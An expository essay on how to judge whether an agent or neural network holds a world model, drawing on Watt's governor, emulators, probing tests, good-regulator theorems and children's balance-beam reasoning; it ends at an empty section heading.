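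A system can run without input and still be unable to work out what would happen. *Representing Time of Day* (Bechtel, 2011) describes the daily clock in the cells of fruit flies. A gene called *per* codes for a protein that shuts the gene down. As the protein breaks down, the gene becomes active again, and the cycle takes about 24 hours. Such clocks keep going without daylight or other outside cues, and they can be wrong, as in jet lag. But a fly can't run its clock ahead to find out what would happen if dawn came early, as it could with a world model.

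### The steam-engine governor

In 1995 Tim van Gelder argued that a device can control something well without representing it, and that minds may resemble such a device more than they resemble a computer. His example was the governor that James Watt adapted from windmills to keep a steam engine at a constant speed. It works as follows:

1. The load on the engine falls, so the engine speeds up and turns an upright spindle faster.
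2. Two hinged arms on the spindle, each with a heavy ball at the end, swing outward and upward.
3. A linkage from the arms partly closes the steam valve.
4. The engine gets less steam and slows down. If it becomes too slow, the arms drop and the valve opens again.

Van Gelder contrasted Watt's governor, which doesn't measure or calculate anything, with an imaginary computer that measures the engine's speed, compares it with the target, measures the steam pressure, calculates the necessary change and adjusts the valve. The computer needs symbols for speed and pressure.

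Van Gelder thinks it is a mistake, though a tempting one, to say that the angle of the governor's arms represents the engine's speed. One of his reasons is that the standard explanations of the governor never mention representation. Bechtel replies that they rely on it without using the word. The valve can't respond directly to the speed of the flywheel, so Watt added the arms to turn speed into an angle, which the linkage can use. Van Gelder also objects that a correlation between angle and speed would not be enough for representation. Bechtel agrees, but says that the valve also uses the angle as a representation of speed.

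Van Gelder also denied that angle and speed are properly correlated, because the arms take time to move and the angle lags whenever the speed changes. The best answer to this comes from Nielsen, whose analysis Bechtel adopts. It starts from an equation that van Gelder himself had used:

φ″ = (nω)² cos φ sin φ − (g/l) sin φ − rφ′

φ is the angle of the arms from the vertical, φ′ the rate at which it is changing and φ″ its acceleration. The engine's speed is ω, n reflects the gearing, l is the length of the arms, r the friction at the hinges and g the acceleration due to gravity. When the angle is steady, φ′ and φ″ are zero and the equation reduces to cos φ = g/(ln²ω²). If the arms are half a metre long and the spindle turns at the same rate as the engine, the arms settle at 45 degrees when the engine runs at about 50 revolutions per minute, and at 60 degrees when it runs at about 60 revolutions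 per minute.

Suppose the speed suddenly jumps from 50 to 60. For a moment the arms are still at 45 degrees, so the angle is out of date, but they have begun to accelerate upwards at about 5.7 radians per second squared. Nielsen solved the equation for speed:

ω = (1/n) √[(φ″ + (g/l) sin φ + rφ′) / (cos φ sin φ)]

With that acceleration, the formula gives 60 revolutions per minute. So while the arms are raised, their angle and motion together give the exact speed. Below about 42 revolutions per minute, these arms would hang straight down and carry much less information about the speed.

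Nielsen's answer shows more convincingly that the information is there than that the governor uses it. Bechtel notes that the valve closes as the arms rise and opens as they fall, so their movement matters. But with a rigid linkage, the valve is equally far open when the arms are at 45 degrees, whether they are rising or at rest. Someone with the formula can work out the exact speed, but the valve's opening follows the speed with a slight lag.

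Van Gelder's deepest reason was that speed and angle continuously determine each other, and he thought this relationship was too intricate for one to stand for the other. Bechtel sees no conflict, because a state can stand for something while helping to change it.

Anthony Chemero was willing to describe the governor in terms of representation, but in 2000 he asked what that description adds when the equations already explain how the governor works. Bechtel replies that the equations, in Nielsen's form, specify what the arms represent. Other critics hold that the label helps people study the governor but corresponds to nothing in the machine. Bechtel answers that a controller can't regulate anything unless it carries information about the relevant conditions, whether or not anyone is studying it.

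The dispute is largely about how little a state can do and still be a representation. Someone judging world models doesn't need to settle it, because even on Bechtel's view the angle of the governor's arms represents only the engine's speed. Nothing in the governor represents how the speed will respond when the valve closes. The trained reactions that may keep a cyclist upright could work the same way, with something in her representing the bicycle's tilt but nothing representing how steering will change it.

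### A controller that predicts

Suppose an electronic controller replaces the arms, and its readings of the engine's speed arrive one second late. The engine behaves like this from one second to the next:

next speed = 0.8 × speed + 10 × valve setting

The engine has been running steadily at 60 revolutions per minute and the target is 50. The controller chooses a valve setting of 0.2, because 0.8 × 60 + 10 × 0.2 = 50. One second later the engine is turning at 50, but the reading that arrives is still 60. A controller that only reacts to readings would choose 0.2 again, and the speed would fall to 42.

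Grush's remedy is an emulator, an inner process that receives a copy of each command and predicts its effect before any feedback arrives. The emulator has already predicted a speed of 50, so the controller selects a setting of 1, which keeps the engine at that speed. When the late reading arrives, the controller compares it with the emulator's prediction for the moment the reading was taken and corrects its estimate if they differ.

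In 2004 Grush proposed that the brain does something similar when it moves a limb, because feedback from the limb arrives too late to guide fast movements. On his theory, people can also run the emulator without moving, which produces mental imagery. The engine controller could try several settings on its emulator and send only the best to the valve. Bartlett Mel's robot Murphy planned this way. It learned how each movement changed the camera's view of its arm, and could then search for a path around obstacles while the arm stayed still.

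The numbers 0.8 and 10 in the emulator stand for how the engine loses speed and how it responds to steam, so the emulator represents the engine's dynamics as well as its state. It can also misrepresent those dynamics. If someone fitted a heavier flywheel that doubled the engine's inertia, the correct numbers would be 0.9 and 5, and the first command would leave the engine at 55 instead of the predicted 50. Many uses of "internal model" require less than this, which matters when theorems are used to infer an internal model from successful control.

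Bechtel accepts emulators as representations, but adds that a controller must be coupled to the thing it represents at least some of the time. A program that happened to use the same equation but had never been connected to the engine would not represent it.

### Harding's tests for neural networks

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned three of the philosophers' criteria into experiments. A pattern of activity in a network represents a property if it carries information about the property, if the network uses that information in its task, and if the activity could in principle misrepresent the property. Harding wrote about language, but the tests also suit a network that receives pictures of see-saws, where the property is which arm has more torque.

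To test for information about a property, the experimenter trains a probe, a small separate model, to predict the property from the network's activity, and then tests the probe on new pictures. If the uncertainty about the torque is 1 bit and the probe's cross-entropy, a standard measure of average error, is 0.3 bits, the activity carries at least 0.7 bits of information about the torque.

To test whether the network uses the information, the experimenter alters its activity so that the probes become less certain about the torque, while their readings for other properties, such as the colour of the blocks, stay almost unchanged. If the network was using the information, its answers should get worse in a way that fits the loss. Harding gives the example of a language model that continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. Without the information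 that the subject is singular, it should give each about 50%. If it switched to "was" and "were" instead, the experimenter would probably have disturbed something else.

Nobody knows in advance how the later parts of a network read the activity, so Harding wants the alteration to work against every plausible probe. This is difficult for torque, because a powerful probe could recompute it from weight and distance after the experimenter had removed it. One of Harding's suggestions is to count only linear probes, which add up scaled activities and can't multiply weight by distance.

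To test for misrepresentation, an experimenter starts with a case the network gets wrong. Suppose the network is shown a picture with three weights on peg 2 of the left arm and two weights on peg 4 of the right, and it answers "left", although the right arm will drop. The experimenter alters the network's activity until the probes read "right". If the network's answer also changes to "right", that is evidence that it had misrepresented the torque. If the answer stays the same, the error may come from how the network uses the torque later.

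Neuroscientists have used similar reasoning with animals. Bechtel describes how Britten and colleagues studied MT, an area of the monkey brain, in 1992. In recordings, cells in MT responded to moving displays. Damage to the area impaired the perception of motion, and electrical stimulation biased a monkey's judgement of ambiguous displays. The recordings alone would have established that MT carries information about motion, but not that the monkey uses it.

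Harding relates each verdict to a single task. Yetman objects that having a map of Toronto should help explain how someone gets between any two points in the city, not just along one route. Yetman's standard is better for world models. A network that represents torque should be able to use that representation both to predict which arm will drop and to choose where to add a block.

In another respect Yetman's conditions are easy to meet. Yetman discusses an imaginary translation program that groups English words by the pairs of letters in them. Given "kitty" for the first time, the program puts it with "kitten" and gives the same French translation, *chaton*. Yetman counts these groups as representations. If that is right, a network that sorted new see-saws by their resemblance to old ones could also have representations, without any model of how a beam behaves.

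Similarly, a network could pass all of Harding's tests for torque without representing how the beam will move. To test whether it does, an experimenter could alter the activity that stands for the beam's tilt and speed, and check whether the network's predictions for the following moments change as a real beam's motion would.

### A checklist

Anyone who claims that an agent represents a system's dynamics should first say which aspects of the system they mean and over what range of cases. The remaining questions are about the internal state that supposedly represents those aspects.

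| Question | Evidence that would count | Tree rings | Watt's governor | Controller with an emulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is it supposed to represent? | A statement made before the test | The tree's age | The engine's speed | The engine's speed and its response to the valve |
| Does it carry information about that? | Accurate readings in new cases | Yes | Yes, while the arms are raised | Yes |
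| Does the agent use the information? | Altering the condition changes behaviour in a way that fits its content | No | Yes, according to Bechtel | Yes |
| Can it be wrong? | Some mistakes disappear when an experimenter corrects the condition | No | Yes, according to Bechtel | Yes |
| Do its internal relations match those in the system, and does the match matter? | Making the match worse makes the agent less successful | They match, but the tree doesn't use them | Only in that a wider angle goes with a higher speed | Yes |
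| Does it cover change as well as the present state? | Correct expectations about the effects of actions | No | No | Yes |
| Can the agent run it without current input? | The agent works out the results of actions it has not taken | No | No | Yes |

Bechtel would call something a representation if it met the conditions on information, use and error. Ramsey, Gładziejewski and Miłkowski would also look for a match with the world that affects the agent's success, at least before calling the representation map-like. Grush would also require that it can run without input. An agent has a world model of the aspects in question only if the answer to every question after the first is yes.

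## Learn what correct behaviour can prove about the inside

Most of the questions on that checklist are about the inside of the agent, but a tester can often observe only its behaviour. Correct behaviour can prove that certain differences exist inside an agent, but it shows much less about what they are or how the agent uses them.

### Why some right answers need memory

An agent watches a ball roll along a straight track and has to point to where the ball will be a second later. In some trials the ball comes from the left and in others from the right, always at the same speed. Just before the agent answers, the room goes dark except for a single flash, which shows the ball at the middle of the track. The agent points right if the ball came from the left, and left if it came from the right. It is nearly always correct, which has a consequence for its insides:

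1. The agent's answer depends only on what reaches its senses at that moment and on its inner condition.
2. The flash looks the same whichever way the ball is going.
3. If the inner condition were the same too, the agent would give the same answer in both cases, or the same mixture of answers if it behaves partly at random.
4. Its answers differ, so its inner condition must differ.

This argument works for an infant, a crow or a network. It also sets a minimum on the agent's memory. If the ball can have eight different velocities and the agent gets them all right, the agent needs at least eight inner conditions, or three bits of memory. These have to include conditions of the body, because a cat might track the ball's direction just by the way its head is turning.

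The inner difference also affects what the agent does, so it is more than a correlation found by a probe. But it may only be a readiness to point right, adopted when the ball appeared on the left. A tester could make this explanation less likely by waiting until after the flash to ask either where the ball will be or where it came from. Even then, the agent could have prepared two movements, one for each question.

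Cosma Shalizi and James Crutchfield prove a general version of the result in *Computational Mechanics*. They group together all histories of a process that give the same probabilities for every possible future, and call these groups causal states. If a camera photographs a freely rolling ball at regular intervals, all histories that end with the same two photographs belong to the same causal state, because older photographs add nothing to the prediction. The ball's causal states therefore correspond to its position and velocity.

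Shalizi and Crutchfield show that any agent that predicts as well as the full history allows must distinguish the causal states, because merging any two would make its predictions worse. It can still divide them more finely. Suppose the ball goes left nine times out of ten after one history and right nine times out of ten after another, and the two histories are equally common. An agent that distinguishes them can be right nine times out of ten, but one that treats them alike will be right only half the time. *Taxonomy of Prediction* (2025) adds that the current causal state and the next observation determine the next causal state, so the agent can update its internal state and forget the earlier history.

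The proof applies in full only to agents that predict futures of every length. For example, two balls might look the same and roll at the same speed towards a block, but one is much heavier. Their futures are identical until they hit the block. If the test stops before the collision, a perfect score is no evidence that the agent remembers which ball was heavy.

An agent can also predict well without knowing what an intervention would do. According to *Causal blankets* (2020), causal states are guaranteed to support claims about what would have happened only if the system is fully observed. For example, an agent could forecast storms well by grouping past days by barometer reading, yet not know whether pushing the needle down would bring rain.

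### Different mechanisms with the same predictions

A weight bobs up and down on a spring without friction. One agent keeps track of its position x, measured from the resting point, and its velocity v. To predict the position after a time t, it calculates

x cos ωt + (v/ω) sin ωt

where ω is the rate of oscillation. Another agent keeps track of the amplitude A, which is the furthest the weight gets from the resting point, and the phase θ, which is how far the weight is through its cycle. It calculates

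A cos(θ + ωt)

Suppose ω is 2 radians per second and the weight is 3 centimetres above the resting point, moving down at 8 centimetres per second. The first agent stores the position and velocity, 3 and −8, and the second stores an amplitude of 5 centimetres and a phase of 53 degrees. Both predict that half a second later the weight will be about 1.7 centimetres below the resting point, and their predictions match at every other moment too. But inside, both of the first agent's numbers keep changing as the weight moves, while the second agent's amplitude stays at 5 and only its phase advances.

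No test of their predictions could tell these agents apart. That doesn't matter for deciding whether they have a model of the spring, because each agent's pair of numbers can be calculated from the other's. But a researcher who searched the second agent for a number representing velocity and found none might wrongly conclude that it had no model.

In "Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines" (1956), the mathematician Edward F. Moore studied what an experimenter can learn about a sealed machine by giving it inputs and watching its outputs. Some machines work differently inside but respond identically to every sequence of inputs. For example, two lamps might each have one button. One lamp has two internal states, on and off. The other counts presses from 0 to 3, then starts again, and lights up at 1 and 3. Nobody could tell them apart by pressing the buttons.

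Moore also proved that for any machine and any finite experiment on it, another machine would give the same results in that experiment but behave differently in some other one. A lamp that seems ordinary might work for a thousand presses and then stay dark. To rule this out, the experimenter must already know something about the inside, such as a limit on the number of inner conditions. If a machine has n inner conditions, any two that lead to different behaviour can be told apart by some sequence of at most n − 1 inputs. So an experimenter who knows how much memory an agent has can conclude more from the same answers than one who doesn't.

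### A table of every answer

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block imagined a machine that contains only a list of conversations and a way of searching it. Its programmers write down every possible conversation of up to an hour in which one side always replies sensibly. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds a conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. After the judge's next sentence, it finds a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on. Its replies are always sensible, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the agent produces it.

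A similar machine could predict the next position of a ball on a track with twenty marked positions. It records the ball's position at ten successive moments and looks up that sequence in a table. The table would need an entry for every possible sequence, which is 20¹⁰ entries, or about 10¹³. This machine satisfies the lower bound because it has to hold the ten positions while it searches, but it has no general rule about how balls move.

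The usual objection is that such tables are too big to exist. Block estimated that an hour's conversation would require 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings of sentences, more than the number of particles in the universe. He answered that he was attacking a definition of intelligence, and a definition fails if a counterexample is even logically possible. The objection still helps someone judging a real crow or network, because a physical agent can't contain a table that large.

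The strength of the size reply depends on the task. A table for the ball would take about 10 terabytes at one byte per entry, which fits on a single large hard drive. Learning the table would be harder, because an animal that saw one sequence per second would need more than 300,000 years to see them all. If the machine's input were twenty positions instead of ten, the table would have about 10²⁶ entries, far too many for any existing computer to store.

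In *Is It Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), Levesque argues that some behaviour does require the right mental qualities. He imagines someone who doesn't know how to add sitting in a room and following a book to find the sum of any twenty ten-digit numbers. A book that listed every answer would need 10²⁰⁰ entries, so it would be too large to exist. Any book that could exist would have to give a method of adding, and anyone who memorised it would have learned to add.

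But a table can also be small. For a ball that rolls freely, only the last two positions matter, so the table needs just 20 × 20 = 400 entries, which an infant or a small network could easily learn. An agent with this table has picked out the facts that matter about the ball, but it still stores what follows from them case by case. The size reply therefore rules out the crudest table but not this one.

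McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, denies that Block's machine is as stupid as Block claimed. A computer could produce the table automatically from an intelligent program. McDermott argues that the table would then be an optimised version of that program, and that we should credit it with the same mental states. His argument is less convincing for a claim about internal representation, because a program might calculate all 400 entries from one rule about motion, but the finished table need not contain the rule. Hanoch Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), replies that the machine's conversation, not its inner processing, would reveal that it lacks intelligence.

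Another of Block's machines, which he also thought wasn't intelligent, imitates a person by calculating the movements of every particle in the person's body. Size is not an objection to this machine, because it would solve the same equations repeatedly and wouldn't need more storage for a longer test. If the person could predict how a see-saw would move, the machine could too, although its equations would describe a human body and not a see-saw. So anyone who finds a detailed simulation inside an agent still has to establish what it simulates.

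### What successful control implies

Several theorems seem to show that an agent that succeeds must have an inner model. The best known is Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's, published in 1970 as "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System". Their regulator responds to the state of a system, and the outcome depends on both the state and the response. The best regulators make the outcome vary as little as possible. According to *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026), the theorem shows that the simplest of the best regulators must be a homomorphic image of the system, which means roughly that each state of the system always gets the same response.

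The simplest of the best regulators always responds to a given state in the same way. If a regulator sometimes gives one response to a state and sometimes another, and the outcomes differ, it could make them vary less by keeping to one response. If the outcomes are the same, the second response is an unnecessary complication.

This is a very weak sense of "model". Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, note that the regulator could do the same thing in every state. By that standard, a doorstop that keeps a door shut whichever way the wind blows would be a model of the wind. The measure of success is also odd, because it rewards constancy. An engine that never starts would score perfectly, since its speed never changes. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) adds that the theorem relies on premises that are very unlikely to hold in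 real settings.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, point out that Conant and Ashby's title also overstates their result, which covers only regulators that are not needlessly complex. Their replacement theorem covers every successful regulator, including those that see only part of their surroundings. An observer can interpret any such regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as new information arrives. But these beliefs may be trivial, and Virgo and colleagues treat the model as part of a stance that the observer can choose to take. Their theorem therefore can't show whether the agent itself has and uses a representation.

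Engineers have a more demanding result, the internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved in 1976. It is easiest to see with the steam engine whose next speed is 0.8 × speed + 10 × valve setting. With the valve at 1, the engine runs steadily at the target speed of 50. If a constant extra load then takes 2 off the speed every second, a controller that opens the valve by a further 0.05 for each unit the speed falls below 50 will bring the engine only to about 47. It can never get the engine back to 50, because at that speed the valve would return to 1, which is not enough to offset the load.

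An integrator fixes this by continually adding up a fraction of the missing speed. Its total stops changing only when the speed is exactly 50, and it then holds the valve open by the extra 0.2 that the load requires. The controller contains a model of the load in the sense that, when no speed is missing, the integrator's total stays constant, like the load. If the load rose and fell in a regular rhythm, the controller would need an oscillator with the same rhythm. Francis and Wonham showed that a controller must contain such a part to remove the error completely and keep doing so when the engine's properties change slightly.

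This principle concerns the dynamics of the disturbance, not those of the engine. The integrator can't be used to predict what the engine would do if the valve opened further, which is what an emulator is for. So even if a crow holds perfectly still in a steady wind, we can infer at most that something in the crow provides a steady correction.

### Agents that reach many goals

Richens and colleagues proved a theorem that bears more directly on world models, which they define as approximations of the probability that a given action in a given state will lead to each possible next state. The theorem covers agents that can pursue many different goals, each made up of up to n sub-goals in a set order. The agent can be imperfect, but its probability of reaching a goal must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

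The proof is a procedure for extracting the probabilities from the agent's choices. Imagine a robot that nudges an upright block, which falls over 30% of the time, and then stands it up again if necessary:

1. A tester asks the robot to nudge the block 100 times and to achieve either of two goals: at most k falls, or more than k falls. The robot has to commit itself by pressing a green button for the first goal or a red button for the second.
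2. When k is 10, a competent robot presses red, because more than 10 falls are very likely.
3. The tester raises k until the robot switches to green. A perfect robot would switch when k is about 30.
4. The tester divides that value of k by 100, which gives an estimate of the probability that the block will fall.

If p is the true probability, the error in the estimate is at most

√[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

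A hundred nudges make a goal with 201 sub-goals. If δ is 0.1, the estimate is within about 5 percentage points of the truth. With a thousand nudges, it is within about 1.5 points.

The assumptions exclude much of everyday physics. The number of states must be finite, the agent must see the whole state, and the probabilities must never change. The agent must also be able to get from any state to any other, so nothing can break permanently. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to less general agents, and to agents that see only part of the state or act partly at random.

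Richens and colleagues prove that nothing about the probabilities can be recovered from an agent that only has to choose the best action for the very next step. Such an agent needs to know which nudge is most likely to topple the block, not how likely that is. If all nudges worked equally well, any choice would be best, whether the block nearly always fell or hardly ever did. The usual see-saw test requires one prediction about one event, so the theorem doesn't apply to a child who passes it.

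Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified procedure on agents in a random artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. With goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for those trained on 10,000. The procedure worked even though the agents failed completely at some goals, which the theorem doesn't allow. But all these agents were built to learn an explicit model and plan with it, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model known to be there, not what it would find in an agent built without one.

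The theorem also doesn't show how the agent makes its choices. Richens and colleagues say it proves only that the agent's policy, its way of choosing actions, encodes a world model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. A lookup table that listed the right button for every goal would encode the same probabilities. The theorem therefore shows that the policy contains the information, but not that the agent uses it in the way that would make it a representation.

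An agent can also reach many goals without knowing what causes what. Suppose two parts of a machine always move together. Richens and colleagues note that an agent can plan without knowing which part drives the other. If someone disconnected the parts, the agent would need to know this. In earlier work, Richens and Everitt showed that an agent that can adapt to enough such changes must have learned a causal model.

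### Using one map and learning another

An agent can also have an excellent model and be unable to learn a new one, like the system in Wu's example that kept using its old map after the connections had changed. Before the change, a tester could have checked all 15 possible connections between the six places, and every shortest route, without exposing the problem. Knowing that the system learned its first map from experience doesn't show that it can learn another, because it may have lost the ability since. Many neural networks have a similar limitation because engineers stop adjusting their settings after training.

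Wu also separates several ways of learning, and success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others. Suppose someone moves the pivot of a see-saw one peg to the left. One agent may adjust its predictions if it is told about the change but not if it only watches blocks rise and fall. Another may learn by watching if someone else picks informative examples. Left to choose its own examples, it might put the same block on the same peg repeatedly and learn nothing.

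Knowing a system's mechanism can justify confidence in its answers to questions nobody has asked it. If the system finds routes by exploring an accurate map outwards from the start, one connection at a time, Wu can prove that it will always find a shortest route. A tester who knew only that every route so far had been correct would have to guess whether the next one would be.

### Patterns of learning and loss

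Behaviour can provide more evidence if the tester also looks at how an agent gains and loses its abilities. The philosopher Gareth Evans suggested this in "Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge" (1981). He imagined a language with only ten names and ten predicates, which form 100 sentences. One speaker might know the meaning of each sentence separately, which takes 100 pieces of knowledge. Another might know the meaning of each name and each predicate, which takes 20. Both understand the same sentences.

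Evans pointed out that the speaker who knows the parts and the speaker with the list would learn and forget differently. The first would understand a new combination of familiar words straight away, while the second would have to learn it. If the first forgot a name, they would lose all ten sentences containing it at once, while the second could lose one of those sentences and keep the other nine. In 1987 Martin Davies developed the idea into a condition on what happens inside the speaker. If the theory derives the meanings of several sentences from one piece of knowledge, the speaker's understanding of those sentences must have one common cause.

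The same approach can separate the table of 400 entries from an agent that predicts the ball with a rule:

next position = 2 × latest position − previous position

Once the second agent has learned the rule, it will predict correctly from pairs of positions it has never seen. If something damages the part that doubles the latest position, nearly all its predictions will be wrong. The agent with the table has to learn every pair, and damage to one entry spoils one prediction. If someone covered the track with felt, so that the ball slowed down, the agent with the rule might need only a few examples to correct all its predictions, but the agent with the table would have to replace its entries one at a time.

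A real agent with a list could deal with a new pair by using the most similar entry, and would often be nearly right, so the tester should include pairs unlike any the agent has met. An injury could also destroy many entries at once if they are stored close together, so a group of errors is better evidence of a rule if the cases have little in common except the rule.

Damage might even distinguish the two agents that track the spring, which no test of their normal predictions could do. If the stored phase were wrong, the agent would still correctly predict how high the weight will rise, but not when. An error in the other agent's stored velocity would usually make both predictions wrong.

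## Score directional predictions

A directional prediction states which way something will move or change, but not by how much. Infants and crows can make one by looking or reaching, and on de Regt's criterion such predictions are evidence of understanding in their own right. But a correct direction is weak evidence of how the agent arrived at it, because many rules give the same answer.

Without air resistance, an object dropped from a height h reaches the ground after a time

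t = √(2h/g)

A stone takes about 1 second to fall 5 metres and about 2 seconds to fall 20 metres, so a fall from four times the height takes only twice as long. Someone who thinks the time is proportional to the height would expect the longer fall to take 4 seconds. But if a tester asks which of two stones will take longer to land, this person will always correctly pick the higher one, and so will someone who has no idea of the times and just believes that higher stones take longer.

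The same is true of any quantity. If a rule's numbers rise and fall with the true quantity, the rule will put any two cases in the right order, however wrong the numbers are, so asking about more pairs of stones wouldn't reveal the errors.

Some directional questions depend on amounts. For example, three falls from 5 metres, one after another, take longer than one fall from 20 metres (3 seconds against 2). Someone who thinks time is proportional to height would expect the single fall to take longer. Many see-saw questions are like this, because a greater distance can make up for a smaller weight. To get those right, a child needs some idea of how much distance makes up for how much weight.

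### Siegler's four rules

Siegler used such problems in his 1976 paper "Three aspects of cognitive development" to work out how children make their predictions. *Learning to Understand the Balance Beam* (Hardiman, Pollatsek and Well, 1986) describes his experiment. He tested 120 children and teenagers, from kindergarten to the last year of high school, on a beam with four pegs on each arm. Some experimented with the beam beforehand, some watched what it did in 36 problems, and the rest had no practice. Each then made predictions for 30 problems, during which Siegler didn't release the beam, so nobody could learn from the results. The three groups did about equally well, which suggests that the practice taught them little.

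Siegler proposed that children use one of four rules:

1. Rule I: compare the weights and ignore the distances.
2. Rule II: compare the weights, and compare the distances only if the weights are equal.
3. Rule III: always consider both. If one arm has more weight and the other has the greater distance, "muddle through", which Siegler treated as guessing.
4. Rule IV: compare the torques.

Each rule produces its own pattern of right and wrong answers. Hofman, Visser and colleagues (2015), in *The Balance-Scale Task Revisited*, list the percentage of correct answers to expect from each:

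| Problem type | Rule I | Rule II | Rule III | Rule IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Weight | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Distance | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Conflict-weight | 100 | 100 | 33 | 100 |
| Conflict-distance | 0 | 0 | 33 | 100 |
| Conflict-balance | 0 | 0 | 33 | 100 |

A total score would hide much of this. On a test with four problems of each type, a child using Rule II gets 16 out of 24, and a child using Rule III averages 16. But the Rule II child misses every conflict-distance and conflict-balance problem, while the Rule III child's mistakes are spread over all three conflict types. Children who move from Rule II to Rule III get worse at conflict-weight problems, even though they now consider more of the relevant facts.

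In Siegler's 1976 study, one of the rules fitted the answers of 107 of the 120 participants. Rule I fitted 23 of the 30 children aged five and six, and Rule III fitted 48 of the 90 older participants. Only 5 of the 30 oldest, aged 16 and 17, used Rule IV, the torque rule. Hardiman and colleagues report that across several experiments only about 20% of adults gave answers consistent with torque. But the torque rule is easy to use once explained, as Siegler found when he taught it to three ten-year-olds. So failing the test doesn't show that a person couldn't learn the rule.

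Siegler's evidence is stronger for Rule I than for Rule III. A child who uses Rule I has to make particular mistakes, such as saying that the beam will balance whenever the weights are equal. Participants counted as using Rule III if they got at least 10 of the 12 non-conflict problems right, got fewer than 26 of all 30 problems right, and departed from the weight rule on more than four of the 18 conflict problems. Anyone who took distance into account but did not reliably use torque could meet these conditions.

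### People who add weight and distance

One such person adds the weight to the distance on each arm and expects the arm with the larger sum to drop. This often works. With 4 weights on peg 2 against 2 weights on peg 3, the sums are 6 and 5, so an adder correctly picks the arm with 4 weights. Addition also gives the right answer for 3 weights on peg 2 against 2 on peg 4, and for 4 on peg 2 against 2 on peg 4. If these were the only conflict problems in a test, an adder would get full marks.

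Normandeau, Larivée and colleagues (1989), in *The Balance-Scale Dilemma*, examined the criticism that Siegler's method leaves out other rules that people use. It is also hard to decide how many errors to allow. In a later version with 24 problems, Siegler accepted a rule if fewer than four answers departed from it. *Statistical Test of the Rule Assessment Methodology by Latent Class Analysis* (1997) calls such cut-offs arbitrary and proposes latent class analysis instead. This statistical method looks for groups of people with similar patterns of answers and estimates how many groups are needed to fit the data, so it can reveal a rule that the tester hadn't thought of.

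Hofman and colleagues applied this method to the written answers of 779 children and teenagers. The best account had nine groups. One gave the answers expected from adding, and three matched Rules I, II and IV. Another mostly followed distance, and one expected the arm with the *smaller* distance to drop. The other three followed no clear rule.

The results were different for children who did the task as an online game with a 20-second limit, immediate feedback and rewards. Hofman and colleagues found only four groups in the answers of 566 such children, and none of the groups matched Rule I, Rule IV or addition. The children were also more likely to be right when the difference in torque was larger, whereas a child who strictly follows Siegler's rules should find problems of the same type equally easy. So the online answers look more like rough estimates that combine weight and distance.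 The two sets of children also differed in age and practice, so it isn't clear how much of the contrast the form of the test caused.

### A network that imitates the stages

A child who gives exactly the answers expected from Rule I may not have that rule stored in memory. The psychologist James McClelland built a small neural network that passed through roughly the same stages as children, although nobody had programmed any of the rules into it. McClelland and Jenkins (1991), in *Nature, Nurture, and Connections*, describe how the network worked.

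The network had 20 input units, one for each possible number of weights (1 to 5) and one for each possible distance (1 to 5) on each arm. The input didn't indicate that 3 lies between 2 and 4, so the network had to learn the order. Two intermediate units received only the weights, and two received only the distances. All four were connected to two output units, one for "left side down" and one for "right side down". If one output's activation exceeded the other's by more than 0.333, McClelland counted that as a prediction that its side would drop. Otherwise he counted the answer as "balance".

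The connections began with small random strengths. During training, the network received problems with their correct answers, and a standard procedure adjusted each connection in proportion to how much changing it would reduce the error. McClelland included problems with equal distances five or ten times as often as others because he assumed that children have more experience with differences in weight than with differences in distance. After every 100 training problems, he gave the network a 24-problem test like Siegler's.

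At first the model answered "balance" to every problem. It then began to judge by weight alone, as in Rule I. Later it took distance into account when the weights were equal, and eventually on some conflict problems too. It sometimes reached Rule IV but did not always stay there. After the initial period, 85% of its test results over four training runs fitted one of Siegler's rules, compared with about 90% for children in Siegler's later study.

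McClelland and Jenkins could also see what changed inside the network. In one run, the units for weight had become organised after 20 rounds of training, while those for distance had hardly changed. Over the next 20 rounds, the distance connections began to organise but were still too weak to affect the answers, so the network kept behaving as if it used Rule I. Its behaviour then changed quite quickly. A tester who saw only the answers would have missed the gradual organisation that led to this change.

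The network has limits as a theory of children's development. McClelland and Jenkins point out that its stages depend on assuming that experience with weight is more common than experience with distance, and that the network processes the two separately before combining them. The network also did better than children on conflict-balance problems during the Rule III stage. Shultz, Mareschal and Schmidt (1994), in *Modeling cognitive development on balance scale phenomena*, later got a closer fit to the human data with networks that build their own structure as they learn.

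Researchers have also looked for sudden changes in children's answers, which would favour stored rules. Schapiro and McClelland, in *A connectionist model of a continuous developmental transition*, discuss a 2001 experiment by Jansen and van der Maas with 314 children aged six to ten. It included a series of problems with equal weights, in which the difference in distance grew and then shrank. Twenty-six children began to use distance partway through and kept using it. Seven began and later stopped, at a smaller difference than the one at which they had started. Jansen and van der Maas took both patterns as signs of a sudden change of rule. Eleven other children started and stopped at the same difference, as one would expect if they just noticed large differences more easily.

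These numbers are small, and nine children also made a lasting switch in a control series where only the shade of the weights changed. Schapiro and McClelland added random variation to the network and let it learn from its own answers during the test. The network then reproduced nearly all of the children's results, although a few children changed more than it did. So the experiment doesn't settle whether children store rules.

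McClelland's network also shows how an agent could compare torques without multiplying anything. Its output units just add a contribution from the weights to a contribution from the distances. But the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

log(weight × distance) = log(weight) + log(distance)

If the contributions followed the logarithms closely enough, the network could get all its problems right. The sum of the logarithms rises and falls with the torque, so predictions of direction alone couldn't distinguish this method from multiplication.

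### How much a perfect score is worth

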